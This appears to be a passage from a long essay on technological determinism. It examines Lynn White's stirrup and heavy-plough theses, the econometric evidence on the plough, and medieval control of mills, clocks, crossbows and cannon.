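The claim of early ignorance fits leaded gasoline less well. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a New Jersey refinery. The next year, several scientists warned a government conference about the danger to the public, but officials let sales resume and left most of the later research to the industry. That choice was partly why officials knew so little in the following decades.

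### What momentum is made of

Hughes wrote in 1987 that even mature systems do not become autonomous. He therefore rejected the idea that momentum is a mild form of self-directing development, in which a system takes over its own direction once it is big enough. His comparison with a moving body is misleading here, because a body in motion keeps going if nobody touches it, while a hydrogenation plant stops unless people deliver coal, pay wages and repair the compressors. Leuna kept going only because people had commitments to it, whether a chemist's career, a manager's reputation or a government's contract.

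The constraint is still real, because there may be nobody who can withdraw enough of these commitments alone. A typist in 1900 could not change the keyboards in every office, so had to adapt to them. A powerful organization in the same situation may only have to pay the cost of changing, so a government can sometimes still change a system when it is too late for a customer to do so.

The removal of lead from petrol shows how people can undo such commitments. In the 1970s American regulators set exhaust limits that most manufacturers met by fitting catalytic converters, which lead ruins. They also required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974, just before the new cars arrived. Owners of older cars could keep buying leaded petrol, so few people had to scrap anything, and demand fell as those cars wore out. Windows displaced the older operating system DOS in a similar way,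 because users could keep much of their existing hardware, as Reason notes. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

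## The stirrup and the plough: whether inventions remade medieval society

In a 1967 essay, Heilbroner asked whether medieval technology had brought about feudalism. The American historian Lynn White Jr. had already come close to arguing that it had. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), he traced the feudal order to the stirrup, and the growth of northern Europe's population and towns to the heavy plough. Both are claims that a technology forced society to adapt. Historians have largely rejected the stirrup claim, but economists have found statistical support for part of the plough claim.

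### From the stirrup to the fief

In 1962 most historians used "feudalism" to mean an arrangement in which a lord granted land, known as a fief, to a vassal who swore loyalty to him and fought for him, usually on horseback. Hemming explains in *The Great Stirrup Controversy* that many of them looked for its origins among the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and Germany in the eighth century.

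White started from an older theory by the German historian Heinrich Brunner, who had argued that the Franks turned to cavalry after fighting a Muslim army near Poitiers in 732, and that their ruler, Charles Martel, seized church land to support the new horsemen. White accepted the turn to cavalry and the seizures, but he thought the seizures had begun too early for the battle to explain them, and proposed the stirrup as the explanation instead.

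A rider with his feet braced in stirrups could tuck a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the horse behind it, a method historians call mounted shock combat. White believed that Martel saw this potential in the 730s, when others had not, and began to rely more on cavalry than on foot soldiers. But cavalry was expensive. White estimated that one horseman's equipment cost about as much as twenty oxen, or the plough teams of ten peasant families, and the rider also needed years of practice. Frankish rulers raised little money in taxes, so Martel paid his horsemen in land, much of it taken from the Church. Men who held land on condition that they fought on horseback became a ruling class, and Martel's successors spread the system across much of Europe.

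White traced further consequences. A 1965 review in International Socialism, a British Marxist journal, summarized some of them: shock combat led to heavier armour, which encouraged ironworking, and the need to pierce the armour led to a more powerful crossbow.

White did not think any of this had to happen. He wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter", and that what people do with an invention depends as much on the state of their society and the imagination of their leaders as on the invention. He ended the chapter by claiming that few inventions had had "so catalytic an influence on history" (quoted in Oxford's Cabinet's *Stirrups*). That claim is compatible with his earlier statement, since a catalyst speeds up a reaction but cannot supply missing ingredients. Elsewhere in the book, though, White describes some results as inevitable, and *Technological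 or Media Determinism* (Chandler, 1995) lists him among the technological determinists.

### Did Martel's horsemen use stirrups?

Archaeologists have found few Frankish stirrups from Martel's time, so White relied heavily on changes in weapons as evidence. The Franks gave up throwing axes and adopted longer swords and lances with a crossbar below the blade. In a radio talk on White's theory, the engineer Lienhard explains that the crossbar kept a lance from going through its victim, so that the rider could pull it out. White inferred that only a charging horseman with stirrups would need the crossbar. But hunters on foot also used spears with crossbars, to stop a wounded boar from running up the shaft.

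Hemming quotes the military historian Matthew Bennett, who wrote in 1995 that pictures suggest riders in western Europe did not use stirrups until at least the middle of the ninth century. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because medieval artists often copied older pictures, and some riders may have had stirrups long before anyone drew them. Still, if Martel had rebuilt his army around the stirrup, artists would probably have drawn it sooner.

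The first attack on White's theory came in 1963, in a review by the English historians Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton called "Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough". Sawyer, who wrote the part on the stirrup, objected that it had made new methods of fighting possible but not inevitable, so it could not by itself explain why the Franks adopted them. White had made a similar point himself when he wrote that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to enter. The objection still weakens his theory, because he then needed another reason why the Franks adopted these methods when other peoples did not, and the main one he offered was Martel's insight. The theory therefore depends partly on the insight of a great man, and there is no direct evidence of what Martel thought about stirrups.

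In a 1970 article, Bernard Bachrach, an American historian of early medieval warfare, examined White's evidence point by point. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Student Book Review* (2016), he argued that Martel's armies barely used stirrups. He also doubted that cavalry had become the decisive part of those armies, which spent much of their time besieging fortified places, where a lance charge is useless. Hemming reports that this article and another by Donald Bullough that year demolished most of the support for White's theory, and that White never answered them.

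Later historians found that change was slow even where riders had stirrups. Philippe Contamine, a French historian of medieval war, accepted that cavalry had become more important in parts of western Europe by the late eighth century. But the Bayeux Tapestry, made more than three hundred years after Martel's supposed reforms, still shows many Norman horsemen throwing their lances or stabbing overhand with them.

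A practical trial also showed that a rider could fight with a lance without stirrups. In the 1980s Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, reconstructed a Roman cavalry saddle from archaeological finds. It had four horns that gripped the rider's thighs and hips. Ann Hyland, a historian and experienced rider, tried one on her own horse and found that it held her firmly enough to thrust with a heavy lance. The trial cannot show that the saddle was as good as stirrups, which may have made the technique easier to learn.

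### Stirrups without fiefs

The last steps in White's argument, from cavalry to land grants and from land grants to a new kind of society, depend on conditions that had little to do with the stirrup. A Byzantine military manual from about 600 recommends two iron stirrups for every cavalry saddle, but the emperor could tax his subjects and pay his soldiers, so he did not have to grant them fiefs. Riders throughout China were using stirrups by the fifth century, but in the seventh the Tang emperors governed through appointed officials.

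The Anglo-Saxons also knew about stirrups but fought on foot at Hastings in 1066. White thought they had failed to understand the device and lost their kingdom as a result, and a follower of Dafoe might say that competition had eliminated a society that neglected a useful technology. But the English infantry held their ground for most of the day, and the Normans had archers and foot soldiers as well as horsemen. In 1302, Flemish townsmen on foot destroyed an army of French knights at Courtrai. If well-drilled infantry could beat knights, rulers did not have to create a class of knights to survive.

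The military historian Stephen Morillo suggests that the cause was instead weak central government. Training infantry to stand firm against a charge takes a government strong enough to assemble and drill them, whereas nobles who already own horses can train their sons at home. Weak central government would therefore favour cavalry, and it would also make rulers likely to pay for service with land. Morillo points to medieval Japan, which also had rural warrior elites. On his account, the Franks could have developed something like feudalism even without stirrups.

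Historians no longer agree on when feudalism began, or even on whether the word describes one system. Some place the decisive change around the year 1000, when local lords took over royal powers to tax, judge and raise troops. If they are right, the change came more than 250 years after Martel died in 741, too late for his cavalry to have been the immediate cause.

Although the evidence no longer supports the theory, Hemming found it in a history textbook published in 2021, which says that the stirrup led to reliance on cavalry and then to a class of full-time fighters supported by their lords. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (Walton, 2019) warns that military historians can assume determinism without stating it, because they seldom discuss the idea directly.

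### A plough for clay

The heavy plough is a better candidate for a technology that changed society, because it could clearly work the wet clay of northern Europe better than older ploughs could. The older kind, the ard, is a pointed tool that breaks up the surface of the soil, which works well on the light, dry soil around the Mediterranean. *The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe* (Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard, 2013) describes the three parts of the heavy plough. A blade called a coulter cuts the soil vertically, an asymmetrical ploughshare cuts it horizontally, and a curved mouldboard turns the slice over.

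Turning the soil buries weeds and manure and brings up nutrients that rain has washed downwards. A farmer who keeps turning it towards the middle of a strip also builds a long ridge with furrows on either side. Water drains into the furrows, so some of the crop survives on the ridge in a wet year and in the furrows in a dry one. The plough also broke up clay so thoroughly that farmers did not have to plough the field again crosswise, as they did with an ard. On light, sandy soil it was less useful and could damage the land over time.

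White inferred from this that the plough had opened the most fertile land in the north, and that more food had led to population growth, specialized trades and towns. The plough needed a team of oxen, often as many as eight, and few peasants owned that many, so they had to pool their animals. White thought sharing them encouraged cooperation in the villages and helped to produce the manor, the estate on which peasants worked under a lord.

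Hilton, who wrote the part of the 1963 review about ploughs, attacked White's use of sources and suggested that White might have reversed cause and effect. A growing population might have pushed farmers onto difficult clay, where they then needed a better plough. Both explanations predict more ploughs and more people in the same places, so for half a century historians could do little to decide between them.

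Another problem is that the heavy plough, like the stirrup, did not take over as soon as it was available. White thought that Slavic peoples had it by the late sixth century, and a Lombard law code of 643 contains an early form of the word "plough". But archaeologists date the earliest high ridges, which an ard cannot make, to around 1000. Some farmers may have had the heavy plough for four centuries before it became common across northern Europe.

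### How much difference the plough made

Andersen and colleagues tested White's theory by comparing regions with different soils. Suppose that two counties grow as follows:

| | Towns in 900 | Towns in 1300 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clay county** | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| **Sandy county** | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The sandy county shows how much growth to expect from everything that affected both counties, such as better trade or fewer raids. The clay county gained three more towns, and if nothing else favoured clay in those centuries, the plough explains them. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It partly answers Hilton, because population growth does not change a county's soil. Population pressure may still have sent farmers onto the clay, but in that case the pressure and the plough together produced the growth.

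The working paper covers 269 European regions in each century from 500 to 1300. For every region, the economists calculated the share of land that had both luvisol, a soil with more clay below the surface than at the top, and good conditions for growing wheat. They counted cities from a historical atlas and took population densities from a Dutch database. Their basic equation is

*y* = β × ln(1 + *clay share*) × *after* + region effect + century effect + controls,

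where *y* is a measure of cities or population and *after* is 1 from the year 1000 and 0 before it. The region effect removes permanent differences between places, such as a good harbour, and the century effect removes changes common to all of Europe. The controls allow for temperature, universities, distance from the coast, a Roman past and suitability for rye.

β was 0.635 when *y* was the logarithm of population density. For a region entirely of suitable clay, the equation gives 0.635 × ln 2, or about 0.44, which means a population about 55% denser than it would otherwise have been. But suitable clay covered only about a tenth of the average region, and the same calculation gives an increase in density of roughly 6% there.

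The number of cities per million square kilometres rose from 205 in the year 900 to 321 in 1300. Andersen and colleagues estimate that it would have reached 305 without the heavy plough, so the plough accounts for about 14% of the increase. It also accounts for about 8% of the increase in population density. These are substantial effects for one farm implement, but most of the growth would have happened without it. Andersen described its effect in stronger terms in an interview for ScienceNordic's *How the heavy plough changed the world*, saying that it had "started an upward spiral in new areas".

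The economists also found that clay regions had no consistent advantage in the early centuries. Their populations pulled ahead from about 900, and their number of cities did so one or two centuries later, as one would expect if food had to support more people before it could support more towns. The economists then repeated the analysis using land suitable for potatoes, which Europeans did not have until after Columbus, instead of clay. This land made no significant difference, so the result does not simply reflect good farmland in general.

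The economists had better data for Denmark, which has both clay and sandy soils. They used a detailed soil map of 25 historical counties and a Danish historian's dates for 63 towns, estimated partly from the age of their main streets, market squares and churches. Counties with more clay gained more towns. One rival explanation was that royal power had shifted towards the island of Zealand, in the east, after the kingdom united in the late 900s. To test this, the economists looked only at Jutland, in the west, and still found an effect, though a smaller one.

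The size of the Danish effect is less certain than its direction. The working paper attributes 70.6% of Danish urbanization to the plough. Two years later, a summary of a revised version, *The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe* (Skovsgaard, 2015), attributed to it more than 40% of new Danish towns and more than 15% of new European cities. The journal article, *The heavy plow and the agricultural revolution in Medieval Europe* (Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard, 2016), puts the Danish evidence first and reports a similar result for Europe.

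The European population figures are the weakest part of the study. Nobody took a national census in the Middle Ages, so the database spreads rough national estimates over smaller areas. Neighbouring regions then resemble one another partly because their figures come from the same estimate. When the economists allowed for this, the population result no longer met the usual standard of statistical significance, though the result for cities still did.

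Soil is also only a stand-in for ploughs, since nobody knows how many farmers in each region had one. If another innovation spread at about the same time and worked best on clay, the plough's estimated effect would include that innovation's effect too. Medieval.eu's *The Heavy Plough and the Economic Development AD 900 -1300* quotes Skovsgaard's admission that the results do not cover the new horse harness or three-field rotation, in which farmers left a third of their land unsown each year. Migration could also exaggerate the effect, because families moving from sandy regions to clay ones would widen the gap between those regions even if Europe's total population stayed the same.

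Despite these problems, White was probably right that the plough helped northern Europe to grow. The result for towns appears in two separate sets of data, and the way the plough works on clay explains why the plough would have this effect. Hilton's doubts about White's sources may still be justified.

### A cause that does not settle the outcome

A technology causes a change if the change would have been smaller, later or less likely without it. It determines the change only if the same result would have followed whatever else people did. Andersen and colleagues have good evidence that the plough caused growth. They did not try to show that it determined growth, and their averages include clay regions that grew slowly.

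White's defenders can fairly say that he seldom claimed more than causation. Bachrach showed that White had the history of the stirrup wrong, but whether White was a determinist is a separate question, and the historian Alex Roland returned to it long afterwards, in a 2003 reassessment of the book. The answer depends on what White thought would have happened if Martel had overlooked the stirrup. By White's own account, the Franks would have gone on fighting much as before.

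The study of the plough also leaves White's social conclusions untested, because it measures towns and population, not manors or cooperation between villagers. The historical record gives determinism little support. Farmers worked heavy clay with heavy ploughs in both Lombardy and England, but by the late twelfth century the cities of Lombardy largely governed themselves, while the English lived under a strong king and many of them were serfs, bound to a lord's manor. England also changed while the plough stayed much the same. In 1300 a large share of English peasants were serfs, but by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared. The Black Death had killed so many people that surviving workers could bargain for better terms, and lords who insisted on the old terms often lost workers to other manors.

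## Mills, clocks and cannon: who directed medieval tools

On many English manors around 1300, a tenant who ground grain anywhere but at the lord's mill risked a fine. Opponents of the idea of autonomous technology can build an argument on facts like this. Medieval Europeans invented or adopted many devices, including the windmill, the mechanical clock and eyeglasses, but lords, churches, towns and guilds decided who could use them and for what. If a society can be inventive while its institutions direct its tools, self-direction is not a property of technology in general.

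One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all technology. Kelly comes close to making such a claim, since he applies his theory to blowguns as well as light bulbs. But Ellul holds that only modern technique is autonomous, so he could accept the whole argument without changing his position.

### Was the Middle Ages "a-technical"?

Ellul made a stronger claim about the Middle Ages than his theory required. The Frailest Thing's *Christianity and the History of Technology*, a long essay on this debate, explains that he called medieval society "a-technical" and saw hardly any technique in it outside architecture. He blamed Christianity for the decay of Roman methods in administration, industry and transport. He thought Christians then kept technical work within narrow limits because they judged it on moral grounds, like everything else. On this account, a lord's control of a mill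 does not contradict the theory, because standards from outside technology still had force in 1300 and have lost it since.

His description of the period is hard to accept. SPAB, a British society that protects old buildings, reports in *Mills and the Anglo-Saxon [Agri]cultural Revolution* that Domesday Book, the survey of England made in 1086, mentions over 5,000 mills. England probably had between 1.5 and 2 million people then, or at least one mill for every 400 people. The blogger bionicmosquito (2013) quotes a claim from a book by the French historian Jean Gimpel that the French quarried more stone between the eleventh and thirteenth centuries than the ancient Egyptians did in their whole history. Gimpel thought medieval Europe had gone through an industrial revolution, but that phrase is too strong as well. Holt points out in *The Medieval Mill* that people still did nearly all their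 work with their own muscles or those of animals.

White disagreed with Ellul more fundamentally. In his December 1973 presidential address to the American Historical Association, published as *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* (1974), he argued that medieval Europeans came to see technical progress as part of God's will. He thought the burst of invention that followed had continued without a break into his own time. If he is right, modern technology is medieval technology on a larger scale, and what was true of medieval technology should also be true of modern technology.

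Some of White's evidence for the religious attitude is thin. A ninth-century psalter shows the ungodly sharpening a sword on a whetstone while the godly use a rotating grindstone with a crank. White took this to mean that the artist thought God favoured better machines. George Ovitt, a later historian, read many medieval commentaries on the creation story and found less enthusiasm. According to The Frailest Thing, he concluded that writers approved of the mechanical arts but ranked them lowest, and that monks valued labour mainly for its effect on the soul. Benedictines were willing to give up manual work once they could get lay brothers or hired men to do it. Ovitt's findings therefore support half of Ellul's view, since medieval people often subordinated technique to other ends, even though they had plenty of it.

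Gimpel also offers little support for a story of unbroken technical development, because he believed that medieval inventiveness had run out by the fourteenth century. In the 1970s he predicted that the modern West had reached the same point, just before the personal computer arrived. Better evidence of continuity comes from *The Wheels of Change* (2022), an economic study of millwrights, the craftsmen who built and repaired mill machinery. It finds that English districts with watermills in Domesday Book tended to have more millwrights in the eighteenth century, and that such mechanical skill helped determine where industry grew.

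But a continuous history of invention does not show that control over technology was also continuous. Millwrights could have passed down their skills while lords and guilds lost the power to decide how people used those skills. Miller's Book Review's *Against Paul Kingsnorth’s ‘Against the Machine’* uses White and Gimpel to argue that Kingsnorth's "Machine" does not exist. It concedes, however, that monks building windmills worked on a different scale from Amazon, and that size can change the nature of a thing. Someone convinced that modern technology directs itself could also use the continuity to conclude that medieval technology was beginning to do so. It therefore matters how much control medieval institutions had.

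### The lord's mill

The Romans had watermills, and in the second century sixteen of them stood in a cascade at Barbegal, near Arles. Some Roman writers praised the watermill for sparing people work. In a 1935 essay, the French medieval historian Marc Bloch asked why such a useful invention had spread widely only in the Middle Ages. In *The Annales School*, a student paper on the essay, Frohlich reports two of Bloch's explanations, that slaves already did the grinding and that some regions lacked flowing water. Bloch concluded that people put the idea into practice only "under the pressure of social forces".

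This looks like a clear case against Ellul's automatism, because people knew of a better method and left it largely unused for centuries. But the delay may have been shorter than Bloch thought. *The Myth of Mills* (2025), by the medievalist Lorris Chevalier, cites research on estate records showing that about 75% of monasteries in Charlemagne's time and the century after had easy access to a mill. The big change in the twelfth century was that people used water power to saw timber, work iron and finish cloth as well as to grind grain.

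A peasant household could grind its grain without a watermill, using a quern, a pair of small stones turned by hand. This was slow, but it avoided the miller's toll, which was up to 10% of the grain according to Redbournbury Mill, a working mill in Hertfordshire. A 10% toll took about five weeks' bread a year from a family. Some households were short of bread but had time to spare, so the quern suited them better.

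Many lords therefore made the choice for them through a custom called suit of mill, which required people living on a manor to take their grain to the lord's mill. They could go elsewhere if the mill was in bad repair or could not serve them within a day or two. Bloch regarded the custom as a means of exploitation, and events at St Albans support his view. In the 1330s Abbot Richard of Wallingford confiscated the townspeople's querns and paved a floor of the abbey with the stones. During the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, the townspeople broke in and took the stones back. River Ver's *Mills Of The Ver Valley*, a local history, says that the abbey's punishments for private milling had helped to provoke the rising there.

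Lords also suppressed rival windmills, even while windmills were still a novelty in England. In 1191 Herbert, a dean at Bury St Edmunds, built one. The monk Jocelin of Brakelond records that Herbert told Abbot Samson nobody should be denied the use of the wind. Samson feared that the townsmen would take their grain there, and swore not to eat bread until the mill was demolished. Herbert had his own men demolish it before the abbot's servants arrived.

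Historians disagree about how typical such cases were, as Winter (2026) describes in *Economics, politics, and custom at the country mill*. Richard Holt argued that only unfree tenants owed suit of mill, while John Langdon found that many free tenants owed it too. Lords dominated milling in many places but never controlled all of it. Langdon estimated that manorial mills made up about 40% of the milling sector in fourteenth-century England south of the Humber, with tenants' mills, town mills and private hand or horse mills making up the rest.

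Rules for using much the same mills also differed a good deal between towns. At Chester the earl had a monopoly of milling in the city. British History Online's *Economic infrastructure and institutions* records that in 1237 his mills on the River Dee were leased for £100 a year, half of all his revenue from the city and more than twenty times the rent of most mills. In Colchester, according to British History Online, townsmen do not seem to have been obliged to grind their grain at any particular mill. From the 1370s some of them put up their own windmills, with no known objection from the watermill owners, so milling there was open to any burgess with some capital.

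The custom lasted long after the Middle Ages. Winter describes how, in the 1690s, the lord of Bovey Tracey in Devon bought a rival watermill, demolished it and put a clause in the lease forbidding anyone to rebuild it. Some northern tenants were still paying to be rid of suit of mill in the nineteenth century.

Lords also helped technology spread. A watermill was expensive, but the same power that let lords keep querns out of cottages helped guarantee the customers who made a mill worth building. *Mills, cranes, and the great divergence*, which compares western Europe with the Middle East from the ninth to the sixteenth century, finds that lordship and secure property rights explain the spread of mills and cranes better than religion, geography or technical knowledge does. Restrictions may even have encouraged invention. Archives de Maine-et-Loire, a French local archive, suggests that windmills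 spread there partly because watermills had filled the rivers and lords controlled the right to grind.

### Who got the extra grain

Acemoglu and Johnson draw a wider lesson from medieval farming in "Cultivating Misery", a chapter of *Power and Progress*. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Our Thousand-Year Struggle over Technology and Prosperity*, which introduces the book, summarizes their thesis that nobles captured the wealth from better farming, which paid for cathedrals while peasants stayed close to starvation. Acemoglu made the same argument about windmills in an interview that PeepinGoodArgs quotes on a discussion forum. He said that landowners and churches decided who could use the mills and eliminated competition.

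The mills fit this thesis well, though Colchester is an exception. The claim about farming is harder to assess because population growth might also have kept peasants poor. England's population at least doubled between 1086 and 1300. If the harvest and the population both double, people eat no better on average, even if lords take the same share as before. Some of the gains from the plough and other improvements therefore went to people who would otherwise not have been alive. Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that lords could keep wages and rents in their own favour is better supported, since workers did much better when the Black Death made them scarce.

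According to MIT News, the two economists say that we are "greatly better off than our ancestors". But they argue that the gains from technology could take centuries to reach ordinary people, and that institutions had a lot to do with the delay.

### Whose hours the clock struck

Abbot Richard, who paved a floor with querns, also designed one of the most elaborate clocks in Europe. The abbey's chronicle says that Edward III reproached him for spending so much on it when the church needed repairs. Richard replied that later abbots could mend the church, but nobody else could finish the clock.

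In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), the American critic Lewis Mumford called the clock, not the steam engine, the key machine of the industrial age. He thought it grew out of the monks' need to pray at fixed times and then got everyone else used to living by regular hours. Mumford gave monks a large part in technical history generally. *The role of the monasteries in the development of medieval milling* observes that he and Bloch both credited monks with spreading the watermill.

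Mumford's account of the clock is close to forced adaptation, but later historians have found a more complicated sequence of events. In a mechanical clock, a falling weight drives a train of wheels, and an escapement lets the wheels advance only one tooth at a time. This produces hours of equal length, which suited the monks' timetable badly because they divided daylight into twelve parts all year round. In northern France, their "hour" lasted about 80 minutes in June and 40 in December.

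Town governments paid for many of the first public clocks, partly because a fine clock brought prestige. Milan had one that struck equal hours by 1336. The German historian Gerhard Dohrn-van Rossum has shown that towns rang bells to regulate work before they had mechanical clocks, since someone could ring a bell at sunrise without one. Employers wanted to control working time and used whatever means they had.

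The French historian Jacques Le Goff collected examples of work bells from the cloth towns. In 1335 the king allowed the mayor and aldermen of Amiens to ring a bell to mark when workers should start, eat and stop. Twenty years later the people of Aire-sur-la-Lys got permission to build a belfry for the same purpose. But workers sometimes resisted successfully. In 1367 the clergy of Thérouanne had to promise the fullers and other workmen to silence the work bell for good.

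Mumford was right that the clock made a difference. Equal hours let employers pay by the hour and keep the working day the same length in winter and summer, and they let workers prove that an employer had kept them late. But people still had to bargain or fight over how long the working day should be, as they did at Thérouanne. Once a town ran on clock time, an individual had little choice about following it, but the town council had chosen to install the clock.

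### Did guilds help or hinder?

Guilds were associations of craftsmen or merchants with legal privileges in their trades. Many could decide who entered a craft and which methods its members used. In about 1280, the drapers of the German city of Speyer allowed members to use wheel-spun yarn for the weft, the threads that run across the cloth, but not for the warp, the lengthwise threads held under tension on the loom. Their rule is an early reference to the spinning wheel in Europe.

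With this rule, the drapers may have been protecting buyers from cloth that would tear, because wheel-spun yarn was often weaker than yarn from a hand spindle. They may also have been protecting people who made their living with the hand spindle. Two economic historians disagree about which kind of motive was more common and what resulted from it.

Stephan Epstein defended the guilds in a 1998 article that started with a problem in training. A master feeds and teaches an apprentice who is of little use in the early years, and hopes to be repaid by his work later. If the apprentice can leave as soon as he is competent, the master loses by training him and will probably stop doing it. Guilds made apprentices stay for the agreed term, so masters trained more of them. Many then travelled as journeymen and took methods from town to town. Epstein thought that guilds promoted innovation largely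 as a side effect, because most technical knowledge was in craftsmen's skills and memories and could spread only when they moved.

Sheilagh Ogilvie disagrees, arguing that guilds existed mainly to enrich their members. They kept out women, Jews and migrants, and they welcomed inventions that helped members while opposing those that threatened them. She also argues that crafts without guilds trained people and improved their methods, so guilds were not necessary for either. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) distinguish institutions that apply the same rules to everybody from those that give special rules to a particular group. A court that enforces any apprentice's contract is of the first type, and a guild is of the second.

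Ogilvie's comparison with crafts that had no guild is the right kind of test, and it weakens Epstein's claim that training depended on guilds. It does not show that guilds never helped, since the same rules could improve training in one trade and exclude competitors in another. In both cases, rules that people made affected which methods craftsmen used. Epstein's account gives less support to the view that people directed technology on purpose, because the guilds he describes did not intend the innovation that resulted.

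Guild self-interest does not explain every refusal of a machine. Fullers clean and thicken woollen cloth by pounding it in water. A fulling mill does this with heavy hammers, lifted and dropped by pegs on a turning shaft, instead of men's feet. The Myth of Mills notes that the major cloth-making cities were slow to adopt it. Whether the mill was more efficient depended on the cloth. Munro, an economic historian of textiles, argues that English clothmakers gained from the mills, but that makers of luxury cloth in the Low Countries were rational to refuse them, because fulling was a small part of the price of a very expensive cloth and pounding by machine might spoil the fine wool.

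### A ban that nobody obeyed

Weapons are a harder test for the medieval counterexample. In the late eleventh century European craftsmen developed a more powerful crossbow, whose bolts caused terrible wounds. At the Second Lateran Council in 1139, Pope Innocent II banned its use except against infidels. The decree quoted in White's notes condemns archers as well as crossbowmen.

White calls the ban unenforceable because, in the heat of war, every enemy seemed close enough to an infidel. Commanders went on hiring crossbowmen. A crossbowman killed Richard I of England in 1199. In 1215 the English barons made King John promise in Magna Carta to send his foreign crossbowmen home, but they did not demand that he give up the weapon.

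The crossbow case resembles the game between two states deciding whether to adopt a weapon, because a ruler who gave up crossbows would be at a disadvantage against one who kept them. The Church threatened offenders with exclusion from the sacraments, which many of them feared, but it could not inspect armies or punish every breach. An abbot could pull down a windmill on his own land far more easily than a pope could disarm two warring kings.

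However, efficiency and competition do not explain every choice of weapon. White says that a skilled archer could loose several arrows in the time it took to reload an equally powerful crossbow. The longbow made English armies formidable for more than a century, but it required constant practice. In 1365 Edward III ordered his sheriffs to suppress football, handball, cockfighting and other games so that men would practise archery on Sundays and holidays. Similar orders followed into the sixteenth century, but archery still declined. In 1595 Elizabeth I's army replaced the longbow with the musket because less practised soldiers could use it, although White considers the musket the inferior weapon at that date.

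So the gun replaced the bow, which was a better weapon but harder to learn. White admits that nobody knows for certain why Englishmen stopped practising archery. He suggests that they had moved into larger villages, which had taverns and enough people for team games. If so, a change in how people spent their Sundays, which several kings tried and failed to prevent, helped determine which weapon the army used.

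### Cannon for show

White's most surprising example is the cannon. When Florence bought some in 1326, armies already had a very good siege engine, the trebuchet. It had a long arm with a heavy counterweight at one end and a sling at the other. Because the counterweight was always the same, stones of equal size hit nearly the same spot. At the siege of Montségur in 1244, one trebuchet threw a 40-kilogram stone every twenty minutes, day and night, for weeks, which is nearly three tonnes of stone a day.

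Early cannon were expensive, slow to load and inaccurate. When gunpowder was jolted along a road, the lighter charcoal rose to the top, and gunners had to remix the powder before a battle, which was dangerous. White says that for about a hundred years any sensible adviser would have recommended the trebuchet, but that armies had practically discarded it by 1400.

White suggests that rulers replaced trebuchets with cannon "probably because of the cannon's splendid roar and flash", and because owning something so extravagant showed a ruler's status. This is a guess, since he cites no ruler who said so, and there are other possible reasons. Gunpowder became cheaper in the late fourteenth century as Europeans learned to produce saltpetre, its main ingredient. Some rulers may also have expected the guns to improve. White's own notes include a list, from around 1400, of equipment for a great siege,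 with eight trebuchets as well as 128 cannon, so the replacement was less complete than he claims.

If White is right, the case is evidence against Ellul's claim that the measurably better method wins, unless frightening the enemy counts as efficiency too. It also limits what competition can explain, because a prince suffers for a bad choice only when some rival makes a better one. If every prince wants a noisy gun, none suffers much for having it.

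The purchases also help to explain why cannon became good. Gunfounders and powder makers improved them over decades, and buyers who wanted cannon out of vanity may have paid for that work. In terms of Arthur's model, cannon started out worse than the trebuchet but had more room to improve with use. Buyers who cared only about results would have stayed with the trebuchet and never learned how good cannon could become.

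### From the spinning wheel to the printed book

White ends with a chain of effects that he thinks nobody could have foreseen. The spinning wheel reached Europe in the thirteenth century. It made yarn cheaper, especially for plain linen, and in the fourteenth century people bought far more linen shirts, underwear and sheets. Worn-out linen became rags, which papermakers used as raw material. Cheap paper then made it worthwhile to look for a cheaper way of writing on it.

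Invented figures can illustrate the last step. Suppose a manuscript costs 100 coins, of which 60 pay for parchment and 40 for the scribe. If paper costs a sixth as much as parchment, the materials cost 10 coins and the book costs 50. The scribe's pay is the same, but it has risen from 40% to 80% of the cost. A machine that replaces him would therefore save a much larger part of the cost. White says that Gutenberg's achievement presupposed the spinning wheel.

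He had some evidence for the links. A large parchment Bible took the skins of between two and three hundred animals, and a record from Bologna shows that paper was already six times cheaper than parchment in 1280. But he admitted that he had no proof that paper kept getting cheaper. In 1280 the wheel was still new to Europe and most of the linen boom was yet to come, so the wheel cannot explain much of that price difference. Papermakers in the Islamic world had also used linen rags for centuries without anyone there building a press like Gutenberg's, and Gutenberg himself printed about a quarter of his Bibles on vellum. The wheel probably helped to supply the printers with paper, but "presupposition" is too strong a word.

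White used the chain to argue that it is hard to foresee what an invention will lead to. The United States had set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise Congress on the effects of new inventions, and he wondered how such an office would have fared in the Middle Ages. A clever merchant might have predicted more linen, and perhaps more paper, but surely not the printed book. Later events could also overturn a sound prediction. Eyeglasses appeared in Italy in the 1280s and let ageing clerks, teachers and bankers keep working, so an adviser might have warned that younger men would wait longer for promotion. Then famine and plague killed so many people that promotion became faster.

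Such cases undermine the idea that anyone planned the course of medieval technology as a whole, but they don't show that it followed a plan of its own. Spinners wanted to produce more yarn, papermakers wanted rags and printers wanted to sell books, and each group could have pursued its own aim without thinking about the others.

### How far the counterexample reaches

Medieval history refutes the claim that tools direct themselves simply because they are tools. Medieval society was inventive, and its earls, abbots and townsmen set very different rules for using the same kind of mill.

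The second half of the argument, that institutions settled the uses of medieval tools, is true only of some tools. Control was easiest over a large, fixed machine on land that one authority governed. A watermill could not be moved or hidden, but a family could hide a quern in a cottage, and many went on using them. Control was weakest over weapons, because the people who might have agreed on limits were trying to defeat one another. As one would expect from Dafoe's thesis, competition forced rulers to adapt to the crossbow even though the highest religious authority in western Europe had forbidden it in 1139.

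The cases also don't refute Ellul's claim about the modern world. He could agree that Abbot Samson had real power over a windmill and reply that nobody has comparable power over an electricity grid. White's unbroken line of inventions does not refute that reply, because it doesn't show who could stop them. Only evidence about modern attempts at control can refute it. But Ellul can no longer explain medieval control by saying that there was little technique to control. He has to identify what changed. Techniques may have multiplied or come to depend more on one another, or the institutions that had governed them may have weakened.

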